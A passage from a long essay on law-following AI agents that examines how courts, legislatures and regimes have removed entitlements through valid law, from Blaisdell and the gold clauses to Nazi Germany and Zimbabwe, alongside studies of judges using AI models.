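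This argument raises a problem for plans to support people with public payments once their jobs are gone. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state that distributes AI-generated wealth gains leverage over its citizens while they are losing leverage over it. A basic income would replace wages, which employers pay because they need the work, with an entitlement that lasts only as long as the legislature supports it.

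How far states' dependence on citizens explains citizens' rights is open to dispute. Norway has large oil revenues and is still thoroughly democratic, although it was a democracy before it found oil. Retired people supply little labour and no soldiers, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. But the young have their own reasons to protect the retired, and a population in which hardly anyone works would have no such allies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted AI progress. The income shift the argument predicts had not begun when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. They put labour's share of US GDP at around 60 per cent, much as it had been for over a century.

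### Rival systems and the legislator's own vote

Legislators can still reject proposals, and they can use AI too. A parliamentary office could have one model search a lobbyist's draft for hidden exemptions and a second model, from a different developer, check the first. Small parties and unions that can't afford a team of tax lawyers would gain most. A hidden exemption for computing equipment is much harder to pass if every opposition member's AI assistant flags it the same day.

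Competing campaigns may also cancel each other out. The persuasion experiments compared one persuasive chatbot with none, whereas real voters hear from both sides. Vargiu and Nai list competing messages among the reasons the effects may not carry over to an actual election. Small open models can be trained to persuade almost as well as large ones, which makes a monopoly on persuasion less likely.

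Opposing campaigns can cancel out only if both sides have comparable resources, though. The AI-made ads of 2026 came overwhelmingly from groups aligned with one party. Many technical provisions face no organised opposition, because the losses are spread across many people, each of whom loses too little to pay for a campaign. Rival AI companies may fight each other over safety rules and still agree that household savings should be taxed before data centres. If so, they would lobby for the same tax policy, and savers would need their own lobby to oppose it.

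## How courts can change entitlements without any new statute

Savers who defeat a bill in parliament can still lose in court. Constitutions and statutes use general words such as "property" and "obligation", and judges decide what those words cover. If the highest court changes its interpretation, people who relied on the old one may lose some of their entitlements even though the text hasn't changed. A law-following agent then acts on the new interpretation.

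### A mortgage in Minneapolis

The US Constitution forbids states to pass any "Law impairing the Obligation of Contracts". The framers included this clause largely because several states had passed laws in the 1780s that let debtors postpone or escape repayment. In 1933, during the Depression, Minnesota passed a law of that kind. It let courts extend the time borrowers had to buy back a home after foreclosure, until May 1935 at the latest.

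John and Rosella Blaisdell had mortgaged their Minneapolis house to the Home Building and Loan Association, which bought it at a foreclosure sale in May 1932 for about $3,700. Under the old rules they had one year to redeem the house before the lender would own it. A state court gave them two more years if they paid $40 a month, roughly a fair rent. The lender argued that Minnesota had impaired its contract.

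In *Home Building and Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), the Supreme Court upheld Minnesota's mortgage moratorium law by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes reasoned that every contract is subject to the state's power to protect the vital interests of its people, and that this power covers reasonable, temporary relief in a real emergency. Justice George Sutherland dissented, arguing that the framers had written the Contract Clause for such emergencies, so an emergency could hardly justify relaxing it.

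Minnesota passed a new statute, but it was void on Sutherland's reading of the Contract Clause. The Court's interpretation made the statute valid without any change to the clause's text. The lender's loss was modest, since the debt survived, interest kept running and the Blaisdells paid rent. The Court still used the clause to strike down state laws in 1977 and 1978. But courts now asked whether an impairment was reasonable, which leaves much to the discretion of the sitting judges.

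### The gold clauses

Many American bonds issued before 1933 promised payment in gold coin of a fixed weight, which protected lenders if the government devalued the dollar. In June 1933 Congress declared these clauses unenforceable, and early the next year the government raised the official price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce. Gold worth $1,000 at the old price was now worth about $1,693 (1,000 × 35 / 20.67), but a bondholder owed that gold would get $1,000 in paper money.

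The Supreme Court decided the resulting Gold Clause Cases in February 1935, again by five votes to four. One investor had demanded $38.10 for a railway bond coupon with a face value of $22.50. He got $22.50 because the Court held that private contracts could not obstruct Congress's power over the currency.

John Perry held a $10,000 Liberty bond, which the government had sold to pay for the First World War, and he claimed $16,931.25 for it. Hughes agreed with Perry that Congress had no power to repudiate the government's own promise, but held that Perry could recover nothing beyond the face value because he had not shown any loss. The law no longer let private people hold or export gold coin, so Perry would have had to exchange the gold for ordinary dollars, and prices had fallen since the government issued the bond.

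If an agent had been asked whether the Treasury should pay Perry the extra $6,931.25, it would have had to answer no, even if its developers had trained it to treat public debts as sacred under the Constitution. This is because the Court had decided that Perry lost no money when the government violated his constitutional right, even though the right still existed.

### Fifty years of rights in Hong Kong

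The American judges were at least independent of the legislatures whose measures they reviewed, whereas in Hong Kong a political body has final authority to interpret the constitution. When Britain handed the city to China in 1997, a constitutional document called the Basic Law promised that the city's capitalist system and way of life would stay unchanged for fifty years. The Basic Law also gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's national legislature, the power to interpret it. Hong Kong's courts interpret the document in the cases before them, but the Standing Committee can overrule their interpretation for future judgments.

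The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress first interpreted Hong Kong's Basic Law in 1999. That January, Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal had ruled that mainland-born children of the city's permanent residents had a right to live there, even if the parent had become a permanent resident only after the birth. The Hong Kong government warned that well over a million people might come, and asked Beijing for an interpretation. In June the Standing Committee announced that a parent must already have been a permanent resident when the child was born, and that the child also needed the approval of the mainland authorities. Families who had already won in court kept their judgments, but everyone else in the same position lost the right. In December the Court of Final Appeal accepted that the interpretation bound it.

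In 2016 the Standing Committee interpreted the article on oaths of office, and Hong Kong's courts then removed six elected legislators over oaths they had taken weeks before the interpretation. Voters lost the representatives they had chosen, although the election law had not changed.

All of this was lawful under the Basic Law, which had contained the interpretation power from the start. Elsewhere, a government usually has to change who sits on the highest court, for instance by adding judges, before it can steer the interpretation of a right so directly. Judges can also use interpretation to resist a government, as India's Supreme Court did when it claimed the power to strike down constitutional amendments.

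### Where courts use AI in 2026

AI could influence legal interpretation without anyone packing a court or amending a constitution, because judges have begun to consult it. Surveys suggest that most US federal judges use AI tools in some capacity, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on an April 2026 lecture by law professor Eric Posner. One appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He disclosed this in his opinion, and that question did not decide the case.

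As early as September 2023, Lord Justice Colin Birss of the Court of Appeal in England described using generative AI to help draft judicial opinions (Avery, 2026). A review by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen, described in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), found courts using AI for judicial as well as administrative tasks, mostly without attracting attention. In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026) use the term "simulated judgments" for an emerging practice in which the model contributes to the written opinion while a human judge keeps control of the decision and responsibility for it.

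Private arbitration may rely on AI more heavily before the courts do. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform that it says will deliver faster and much cheaper rulings. Posner doubts that AI will replace judges, but expects them to rely on it more and more behind the scenes, sometimes without saying so. Undisclosed reliance would be hard to correct, since a losing party can't challenge a recommendation it has never seen.

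### What happens when a model decides the case

Posner and Shivam Saran have run two experiments that compare models with real judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The appeal had four versions. The defendant was either remorseful and had worked for reconciliation, or was unrepentant and mocked the tribunal, and the precedent supplied favoured either upholding the conviction or reversing it. The researchers ran each version 25 times.

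GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, much as law students had done, while the judges did roughly the opposite. When the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, a rate 60 percentage points higher than the judges'. Prompts designed to make the model decide more like a federal judge did not work. The comparison is rough because the precedent was persuasive rather than binding, the model received only summaries of the longest documents, and all 100 runs came from one model rather than from independent judges.

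The second experiment concerned a car accident in which a passenger suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so $500,000 depended on which state's law applied. In some versions the court had to follow a firm rule, under which the location of the accident settled the question, and in others a looser standard, under which judges chose whichever state was most closely connected to the dispute. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) report that GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the 61 federal judges who had decided the same case did so 52 per cent of the time.

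The judges seem to have disliked the cap. The law required it in 46 per cent of their cases, but they applied it in only 31 per cent. Posner and Saran suspect the judges wanted an injured woman to receive full compensation, and note that fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps as unconstitutional. Some of the "errors" may also have been legitimate uses of the discretion the looser standard gives judges.

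On this evidence, a model would be less likely than a human judge to take away an entitlement because it seemed unfair in a particular case. A lender with a valid mortgage might welcome that. But GPT-4o also changed its decisions when the researchers swapped one precedent for another, as a faithful follower of precedent should. It would apply a ruling like *Blaisdell* as readily as it had applied the older reading. A perfectly consistent model would not slow down a change in the law the way judges do when they quietly resist a precedent.

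This consistency may not hold when questions are reworded. An earlier study of contract interpretation used five scenarios and only 20 machine-written paraphrases of each question. Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) built on that study, using 2,000 paraphrases for each scenario. *Not ready for the bench*, by Purushothama and colleagues (2025), reports that the models in Choi's study gave unreliable answers when the phrasing changed, in ways that differed from model to model. Purushothama and colleagues' own tests also found unstable interpretations that diverged from human judgments. Posner and Saran summarise another experiment, in which some older models gave inconsistent answers to the same question in up to half of the disputes.

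These findings conflict less than they seem to. Posner and Saran gave their models a full case file, and in the accident case they asked a question designed to have one right answer. Their results mostly held up with other prompts, and the newest reasoning models did best. Choi's scenarios depended on what ambiguous contract terms mean. Models may well be reliable when the law clearly supports one answer and erratic when it doesn't. Judges reinterpret rights mostly in the unclear cases, where a clerk who words the question, or a litigant whose brief the judge pastes into the prompt, could change the answer.

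The company that trains the model has influence too. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) argues that private interests shape language models and make them unreliable guides to what words mean. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) proposes that the judiciary run its own secure environment for testing frontier models. Judges could then compare models before relying on one, although private companies would still have trained them.

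### Law as a prediction about courts

A law-following agent that settles unclear legal questions by its own reasoning may reach a bizarre conclusion and act on it at scale. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would probably rule, which ties its conduct to a human source of authority. The idea goes back to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who defined the law in 1897 as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact".

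Predicting what a court will decide can give a different answer from legal reasoning. In the car accident experiment, an agent that reasoned as GPT-5 did would have mispredicted the human judges' decisions nearly half the time. A good predictor would have had to learn that judges avoid damage caps and treat that habit as part of the law. Posner and Saran leave open whether developers should train AI to obey the formal law or the law as courts apply it.

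A stranger problem arises if the courts themselves use AI. Suppose it is unsettled whether a pension already earned counts as "property" that the state must pay for if it takes it away. Unaided judges would side with the pensioner with probability *h*. With probability *a*, however, a judge simply adopts the recommendation of an AI assistant. If the assistant recommends against her, her chance of winning is

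(1 − *a*) × *h*

Suppose *h* = 0.6, so that unaided judges lean her way. If the assistant recommends against her, her chance of winning drops below one half once *a* exceeds one sixth. If judges adopt the recommendation a fifth of the time, she wins with probability 0.48 when the assistant is against her and 0.68 when it is for her. The pension office's agent is built on the same model, so its own recommendation would match the likelier outcome in both cases. Its accuracy would be evidence of how much judges rely on the model, not of how well the model interprets the constitution.

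This is harder when the law is clearer. If unaided judges would side with her nine times in ten, they would have to adopt the model's recommendation against her more than 44 per cent of the time before she became more likely to lose than win. These numbers are invented, and real judges would probably defer more on dull technical points than on a famous constitutional right.

Machine learning researchers call this a self-fulfilling feedback loop, in which a model's predictions lead to decisions that confirm them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the related example of a lender that uses a model to decide who gets a loan, so later data cover only the people the model approved. Something similar could happen to the pensioner. If the office's agent predicts that she would lose in court, it stops paying her, and if her own AI adviser predicts the same, it tells her not to sue. No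 court then hears the case, so no ruling can show that the predictions were wrong. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds a slower loop, in which biased legal work by one generation of models becomes training data for the next.

Human lawyers have always faced a mild version of this loop. They predict how judges will rule, judges read what lawyers write, and a widely shared prediction can become doctrine. But lawyers disagree, and some take cases that most colleagues think hopeless. Choi found that models from different companies also disagree, which weakens the loop as long as courts and agents don't all use the same model. The "legal monoculture" that Kolt fears would remove that safeguard and also make the advice that other institutions receive more alike.

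O'Keefe and colleagues partly address this problem with a rule that an agent may not base its prediction of a ruling on bribing or intimidating the judge. They compare the agent to US federal courts that must apply state law and predict how the state's highest court would rule. A federal judge could not properly base that prediction on the swing justice being easily bribed. The rule excludes corrupt influence, but it does not cover a judge who follows an AI assistant's advice or a company that files persuasive AI-written briefs in a hundred cases, because neither is corrupt. To keep AI influence out of its prediction, the agent would also have to ask how judges would rule without advice from models like itself, and evidence about that will become scarce if nearly all judges use them.

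Many legal questions never reach a court, particularly those about the internal conduct of government. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and usually delegates this to lawyers at the Department of Justice. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could require government agents to reject an interpretation they think is wrong, and leave the question open. If Congress could not, the executive would in practice define many of the legal limits on its own agents.

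### One judge and every agent at once

O'Keefe and colleagues also imagine a single federal trial judge changing how every law-following AI interprets the law. An honest mistake or an eccentric legal philosophy would then take effect everywhere at once, and anyone with a stake in how the agents behave would have reason to pressure that judge.

Ordinary legal practice reduces the effect of such a ruling. A trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, and since *Trump v. CASA* in 2025 a federal court's order can generally protect only the people who sued. Officials elsewhere may wait for an appeal. An agent that predicts how the highest court will rule should give one trial judge's opinion little weight. The danger is greatest if agents treat the newest ruling on a point as the law, or if Congress assigns disputes about agents to one court.

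O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of trial judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first. Congress already sends certain election cases to three-judge panels because those decisions need unusually broad public acceptance. Suppose one judge in ten holds an eccentric view of property. A litigant who can choose where to sue may be able to find one who does. On a randomly chosen panel of three, the chance that at least two hold the view is 2.8 per cent (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

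That calculation assumes the three judges decide independently. If all three ask the same model what "property" means and adopt its answer, the panel gives the pensioner no more protection than a single judge would.

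## Expropriation and persecution carried out by valid law

The mortgage and gold clause rulings cost creditors money. Governments have also used valid law to take whole territories, hereditary incomes and citizenship, but they seldom relied on law alone. In the four cases below, officials combined lawful steps with others that broke the law of the time or probably did. A law-following agent would have refused to help with the illegal steps. How much that would have helped the victims depends on whether the taking could have gone ahead without those steps.

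### Native American land, 1830 to 1903

In the 1820s the Cherokee Nation held land in the south-eastern United States under treaties with the federal government, and Georgia wanted that land. In May 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, by 28 votes to 19 in the Senate and by only a few votes in the House. The Act let the president offer tribes land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their homes and gave him $500,000 to do so. It did not authorise force, and it expressly left existing treaties intact.

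Georgia meanwhile extended its laws over Cherokee territory and barred Cherokees from testifying against white people. It also required white residents there to hold a state licence, and in 1831 it sentenced the missionary Samuel Worcester to four years' hard labour for living there without one. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the judgment, kept Worcester in prison until January 1833 and distributed Cherokee land to its citizens by lottery. President Andrew Jackson did nothing to make the state comply.

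In December 1835 a small group of Cherokees, without authority from their own government, signed the Treaty of New Echota, giving up all Cherokee land in the east for $5 million. The elected principal chief, John Ross, protested that nearly all his people rejected the treaty, but the Senate approved it by 31 votes to 15, just enough for the required two-thirds majority. In 1838 soldiers rounded up about 16,000 Cherokees and forced them west, and by a common estimate about 4,000 died.

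An agent that refused illegal orders would have had clear grounds to refuse Georgia's after March 1832. The federal round-up is a harder case. Although people who have no authority to sell a nation's land normally cannot bind that nation, the Senate had approved the treaty, and American courts do not ask whether the right people signed a treaty once the Senate has approved it. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1857 in a case about the Seneca. An agent that acted on its prediction of how a court would rule would therefore probably have drawn up the orders for the round-up.

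Later takings of tribal land needed less force. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the president could divide a reservation into private plots, usually 160 acres for the head of a family and less for everyone else. The government then bought the "surplus" land from the tribe and opened it to settlers. The government was supposed to hold each plot in trust for 25 years, but a later amendment let officials end the trust early. Once the trust ended, the owner owed property tax, and many owners sold their land or lost it for unpaid tax. Tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934.

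Under an 1867 treaty, the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache could cede no more of their shared reservation unless three-quarters of their adult men signed. Federal commissioners collected signatures for a sale in 1892. The tribes complained that interpreters had misled the signers, and a later government count suggested that there were too few signatures. Congress still approved an altered version of the sale in 1900. A Kiowa leader, Lone Wolf, sued to stop it.

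Lone Wolf argued that the sale of tribal land broke a treaty. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress had full power over tribal property and could lawfully override the treaty. It refused to examine the alleged fraud and presumed that Congress had acted in good faith. After that ruling, a law-following agent would have had no ground to refuse to process a settler's claim. The Court abandoned the presumption of good faith in 1980, by which time other people had held much of the land for three generations.

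### Japan's samurai, 1871 to 1877

Japan's samurai lost an entitlement after the state stopped needing the work it had paid them to do. Humans would be in a similar position if they lived on property and pensions while machines did the work.

Samurai and their families made up about 5 or 6 per cent of Japan's population. Their lords paid them hereditary stipends, mostly in rice, in return for military service. In 1868 reformers seized power in the emperor's name and won a short civil war. The new government abolished the lords' domains in 1871 and took over the stipends, which consumed about a third of its revenue. In January 1873 it introduced conscription, which left the hereditary warrior class with no military purpose. That December it began to tax the stipends and offered a lump sum to holders of small stipends who gave them up.

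In August 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory. Most holders received bonds worth between 5 and 14 years of their stipend, at 5 to 7 per cent interest. The scale favoured the poor. Someone with one of the smallest stipends received 14 years' worth at 7 per cent, so the interest replaced almost all of the old income:

14 × 0.07 = 0.98

A great lord received 5 years' worth of his stipend at 5 per cent interest, which replaced only a quarter of his yearly stipend (5 × 0.05 = 0.25). But the smallest stipends had never been enough to live on. A typical lower-ranking samurai got about 29 yen a year in interest, well below a labourer's wage. The government kept paying exactly the interest it had promised, while the price of rice roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880.

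Japan had no constitution until 1889 and no elected parliament until 1890, so no higher rule limited what the government could decree. Once the government was in power, every step of the conversion was lawful. The losing side committed the clearly illegal acts of those years, in a series of samurai revolts that ended when the conscript army crushed the Satsuma rebellion of 1877. A law-following agent would have refused to help the rebels but would have helped the government carry out the conversion by calculating the bonds correctly.

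Samurai also dominated the government that took the stipends away, so belonging to the same class as the lawmakers did not protect the people who lost them. But peasants had funded the stipends through their taxes, and many historians regard the conversion as a necessary reform with fairly generous terms. A rule protecting every existing entitlement in 1870 would have kept peasants paying for the stipends.

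### Germany, 1933 to 1941

Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. A month later, after an arson attack on the parliament building, an emergency decree suspended the basic rights in the constitution. Hitler then proposed the Enabling Act, which would let his cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that contradicted the constitution. Passing the act required the votes of two-thirds of the deputies present, in a session attended by at least two-thirds of all deputies.

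On 23 March the Reichstag passed the Act by 444 votes to 94. None of the 81 Communist deputies voted. According to the Bundestag's history page *National Socialism (1933–1945)*, they were under arrest, in hiding or in exile. Anne Frank House's *The Enabling Act* adds that members of the SA and SS, the Nazi party's armed organisations, surrounded the building.

Whether the Act was valid is still disputed. Excluding the Communists seriously breached their parliamentary immunity but did not by itself change the result, since the Act got 444 votes and would have needed 432 if all 647 members of the Reichstag had attended. Intimidation may have changed the result, because the Catholic Centre Party's deputies voted with armed men outside. The party held 73 seats, and the Act could not have passed a full Reichstag without its support. German courts accepted the Act, and an agent predicting their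 rulings would have accepted it too.

After that, nearly everything the regime wanted could become law within days. By the Bundestag's count, the Reichstag passed seven more laws while the government enacted 986. From 30 June to 2 July 1934, Hitler had dozens of rivals and critics murdered, and on 3 July his cabinet passed a law declaring the killings lawful. A law-following agent would have refused to help with the killings on 30 June, but if asked on 4 July whether to open a murder investigation, it would have had to say that there was no crime.

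A law of July 1933 let the Nazi interior ministry withdraw citizenship from emigrants who had "violated their duty of loyalty", and let the state confiscate their property. *Die Ausbürgerung deutscher Emigranten durch das NS-Regime 1933-1945* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025), by the German parliament's research service, describes how officials applied the law. At first they compiled reasons for each name. The foreign ministry got Albert Einstein left off the first list because of his worldwide reputation, though he was on the second. By the end of 1936 officials had published only 291 names. In March 1937 the SS leader Heinrich Himmler ordered the police to stop making "time-consuming inquiries" into individual cases, and by April 1945 the total had reached 39,006. The earlier inquiries had slowed the persecution modestly. AI agents could investigate every case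 thoroughly at almost no cost, so a government that used them could follow the procedure without slowing down.

The seizure of property began with a decree in April 1938 that ordered Jews to register everything they owned if it was worth more than 5,000 Reichsmarks in total. In a confidential report that November, the Reich Economy Ministry (1938) put the available assets at 7.1 billion Reichsmarks after debts and discussed how much of that the state could seize at once.

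On 9 and 10 November, Nazi mobs burned synagogues, wrecked businesses and killed Jews across Germany. Arson and murder were still crimes under the German penal code, but the police mostly stood aside. On 12 November the government used the attacks as its occasion to order Germany's Jews to pay it a billion Reichsmarks in "reparations". The Jewish Museum Berlin's *Decisive Defense and Hard Reparations* describes how tax offices used the April forms to calculate each household's share, at 20 per cent of its assets and later 25 per cent. In the town of Parchim, 84-year-old Helene Gumpert got a demand for 2,800 Reichsmarks, which at 20 per cent implies assets of about 14,000. The first instalment was due in two days, and she had no right to object. She died destitute in 1941.

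The Eleventh Decree to the Reich Citizenship Law, of 25 November 1941, completed the process. It stripped Jews living abroad of German citizenship and transferred their property to the state. "Abroad" included most of the places in occupied eastern Europe to which the regime was deporting German Jews, so the state acquired a family's property by deporting them. The research service puts the number of people who lost their citizenship under the decree at 250,000 to 280,000. Theresienstadt, a ghetto in occupied Bohemia, did not count as abroad, so officials used a 1933 statute on the property of "enemies of the people and the state" to expropriate people deported there.

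No published statute authorised the murders that followed, and the penal code still prohibited murder. A law-following agent should therefore have refused to take part in them, but it could have kept the asset register, sent out the tax demands and cancelled the passports. Its legal ground for refusing weakened in April 1942, when the Reichstag resolved that Hitler was not bound by existing law.

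### Zimbabwe's farms, 2000 to 2012

White settlers acquired much of Zimbabwe's best farmland partly through valid law. In 1930, when the country was the British colony of Southern Rhodesia, the Land Apportionment Act reserved about half of all land for a small white minority. Redistribution was slow after independence in 1980, and around 4,500 mostly white commercial farmers still held a large share of the country's land in 2000.

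In February 2000 Zimbabwean voters rejected a draft constitution that would have let the government take farms without paying for the land itself. Within weeks, veterans of the independence war and supporters of the ruling party, ZANU-PF, began occupying farms, often violently. In April parliament added the rejected land clause to the existing constitution. The Supreme Court ordered the police to remove the occupiers, but the government ignored the order. In 2001 the chief justice left office early under pressure, and President Robert Mugabe enlarged the court from five judges to eight. In December the new majority upheld the land programme.

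Owners could still delay individual seizures in court until the Seventeenth Amendment of September 2005. It gave the state ownership of every farm the government had listed, limited compensation to buildings and other improvements, and barred the courts from hearing any challenge to the taking. Parliament passed it by 103 votes to 29, with 100 needed. ZANU-PF had won 78 of the 120 elected seats that year, just short of two-thirds. The constitution reserved another 30 seats for presidential appointees and traditional chiefs, which gave the party its two-thirds majority.

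Mike Campbell, a white farmer, took his case to the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a group of neighbouring states whose treaty Zimbabwe had signed. In June 2008 assailants abducted and beat him, his wife and his son-in-law. That November the tribunal ruled for Campbell and 77 other farmers. All five judges held that Zimbabwe had unlawfully denied the farmers access to a court, and four held that the programme discriminated by race.

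Zimbabwe refused to comply, and its High Court declined to enforce the ruling. SADC's leaders suspended the tribunal in 2010. Campbell died in 2011, and in 2012 the leaders decided that any successor to the tribunal should hear only disputes between states. The other governments had the power to amend their treaty, though South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that that country's president had acted unlawfully in joining the decision.

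In 2000, a law-following agent in Zimbabwe's land ministry would have refused to organise the occupations or defy the Supreme Court. From September 2005, it would have had to treat the listed farms as state property. After the tribunal's ruling, its treatment of the farms would have depended on whether its designers counted a treaty as law even when it conflicted with the national constitution.

### What refusal would have changed

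| Case | Lawful at the time | Illegal or disputed | What a law-following agent would have refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee removal, 1830–1838 | Removal Act; Senate approval of the treaty | Georgia's defiance of *Worcester*; the signers' lack of authority | Georgia's orders after the ruling, but probably not the federal round-up |
| Other tribal land, 1887–1903 | Dawes Act; the sale that broke the 1867 treaty | Alleged fraud in collecting signatures | Deceiving the signers, but not the sale |
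| Samurai stipends, 1871–1877 | Tax on stipends; compulsory bonds | Seizure of power in 1868; the later revolts | Joining the coup or the revolts, but not the conversion |
| German Jews, 1933–1941 | Registration, levy and Eleventh Decree, if the Enabling Act was valid | Arrest and intimidation of deputies; the pogrom; murder | The arrests, threats and violence, but not the register, the levy or the loss of citizenship |
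| Zimbabwe's farms, 2000–2012 | Amendments of 2000 and 2005 | Farm invasions; defiance of the Supreme Court and the SADC tribunal | The invasions and defiance of the national courts, but not the transfer of title |

Refusing illegal orders would have mattered most in Germany, early in Nazi rule. If the police had refused to arrest deputies in March 1933 and the SA had stayed away, the Centre Party might have voted differently and the Enabling Act might have failed. A year later, refusal would have achieved much less, because the regime could by then make its orders legal. In Georgia and Zimbabwe, much of the taking relied on illegal force, so refusal would at least have slowed it. It would not have helped the samurai, or Lone Wolf once Congress had voted.

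The taking succeeded in all of these cases, so they cannot show how often governments attempt it. The illegal steps mostly helped people get control of lawmaking or defeat resistance to it. A company or government that gained influence over a legislature through drafting, lobbying and advice would not need to arrest anyone, so a law-following agent would have fewer illegal steps to refuse.

### Whether extremely unjust statutes are law

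One reply is that the agent in 1941 should have refused because the Eleventh Decree was never law. The best-known version of this argument comes from Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher who had been Germany's justice minister in the 1920s. Radbruch (1946), in *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law*, blamed the legal profession's surrender on positivism, the view that a rule's validity depends on how it was made and not on whether it is just. The soldiers' maxim "an order is an order" did not oblige them to obey orders that served a criminal purpose, but the lawyers' maxim "a law is a law" had no such exception.

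Radbruch still thought that courts should normally apply unjust statutes, because people need to know what the law is. The Radbruch formula makes two exceptions. A statute must give way if its conflict with justice becomes "intolerable". And it is not law at all if its makers did not attempt justice and deliberately betrayed equality, which Radbruch considered the core of justice. He put all the Nazi statutes that treated people as subhuman in the second group.

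H. L. A. Hart rejected this in a 1958 essay, arguing that a statute could be valid and still too evil to obey. His example was a German woman who got rid of her husband by reporting his insults about Hitler to the authorities. After the war, she argued that she had acted lawfully under the statutes of the time, but a court convicted her of depriving him of his liberty (Gross, 2021). Hart believed that the court had declared the Nazi statutes void, though he later acknowledged that the report he relied on had misdescribed the judgment. He thought it would have been more honest to pass a new statute punishing her retrospectively, because the country would then be admitting that it was sacrificing one moral principle to uphold another.

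The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. Fuller preferred a retrospective statute too, but denied that the Nazi system had been a normal legal system with wicked contents. He held that rules count as law only if lawmakers broadly meet certain requirements, such as publishing the rules, making them clear, not changing them after the event and applying them as written. The regime had used secret orders and had legalised the murders of 1934 after committing them. Its judges ignored statutes when the party wanted a different result.

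Fuller's requirements would appeal to engineers because an agent could check many of them without a theory of justice. An agent that applied them would refuse to act on a secret order or to treat the law of 3 July 1934 as binding. But the Eleventh Decree would pass most of these checks. It was clear, the government printed it in the official gazette, and Berlin radio announced the measures, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Nazis to Confiscate Property of German, Czech, Polish and Other Jews* reported at the time. Zimbabwe's Seventeenth Amendment and Japan's bond decree would also pass most of them.

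### The decision of 1968

The status of the emigrants' citizenship remained unsettled in German law long after the war. In 1945 a court in Wiesbaden held that the statutes forfeiting Jewish property had been void from enactment. But a 1947 law in the American occupation zone treated the withdrawals of citizenship as valid, so victims had to prove to officials that they had lost it wrongly. West Germany's 1949 constitution provided for its restoration on request, but local authorities often applied this provision grudgingly.

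The Federal Constitutional Court settled the matter on 14 February 1968, in a case about the estate of a Jewish lawyer who had fled to Amsterdam and was deported from there by the Germans in 1942. It held that the Eleventh Decree violated justice so intolerably that it had been void from the beginning. The lawyer had therefore never lost German citizenship. The court did not force citizenship on survivors who no longer wanted it.

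The law of 1968 contained a rule about what the law of 1941 had been. This is a problem for an agent that settles hard legal questions by predicting how courts will rule. In 1941, it would have correctly predicted that German judges would apply the decree. To refuse on legal grounds, it would have had to predict how a future court would rule under a constitution written after Germany lost the war.

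The formula also covers few cases. German courts used it again in the 1990s against East German border guards and officials who had killed unarmed people trying to escape. But they did not extend it to every confiscation, and in 1991 the Constitutional Court upheld a settlement that left in place the seizure of large estates in the Soviet occupation zone between 1945 and 1949. A 5 per cent wealth tax at the same rate for every owner would fall far short of the threshold.

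Seidel (2026), in *Radbruch Revisited*, considers Radbruch's formula theoretically inconsistent but very useful to courts. Its main weakness, in Seidel's view, is that it does not settle who decides when injustice has become intolerable, or by what criteria. In the dispute over Zimbabwe's farms, four judges found racial discrimination, while the government maintained that it was undoing a racial division of land. An agent applying the formula would have had to choose between those accounts.

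### What each view would mean for an agent

On Hart's view, a law-following agent would have classified the Eleventh Decree as valid law. Any refusal would have to come from a separate moral constraint, and the agent should say so instead of presenting the refusal as a legal judgment. Kolt and colleagues take a similar position on laws supporting genocide. The advantage is that an official who meets a refusal can see that the agent is overriding the law, and can argue about whether it should. The disadvantage is that the developer has to supply the moral constraint, which law-following AI was meant to make less necessary.

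On Radbruch's view, a duty to refuse illegal orders would include refusing to carry out the Eleventh Decree, because the decree would not be law. But Radbruch did not want every official to apply his formula. He would not let even individual judges strike down statutes on their own initiative, and reserved that power for a higher court or the legislature. He also thought that an executioner had no duty to check whether a death sentence was lawful. He was discussing punishment after the fact, which is a different question from how an AI agent should be designed, but an AI agent in a ministry resembles the executioner more than the high court.

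Designers could let the agent stop and refer an apparently monstrous statute to a court. This works only while the courts are independent. It would have been useful in the first weeks of 1933, but in 1941 the court would have told the agent to proceed.

Seidel disputes Radbruch's view that a legal theory led German lawyers to give in. Seidel thinks they lacked moral judgment and personal integrity. If Seidel is right, teaching an agent a better definition of law would not be enough, because even a lawyer who had known Radbruch's formula in 1941 could have decided that the injustice was tolerable.

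## How constitutions put some rights beyond ordinary change

German courts declared the Eleventh Decree void only after the war. A constitution's drafters can act earlier by making some rules harder to change than ordinary statutes, which lawyers call entrenchment. A law-following agent would respect an entrenched rule without needing a theory of justice. How well entrenchment protects a house or a pension depends on who must agree to a change and whether they decide independently.

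### From a simple majority to outright prohibition

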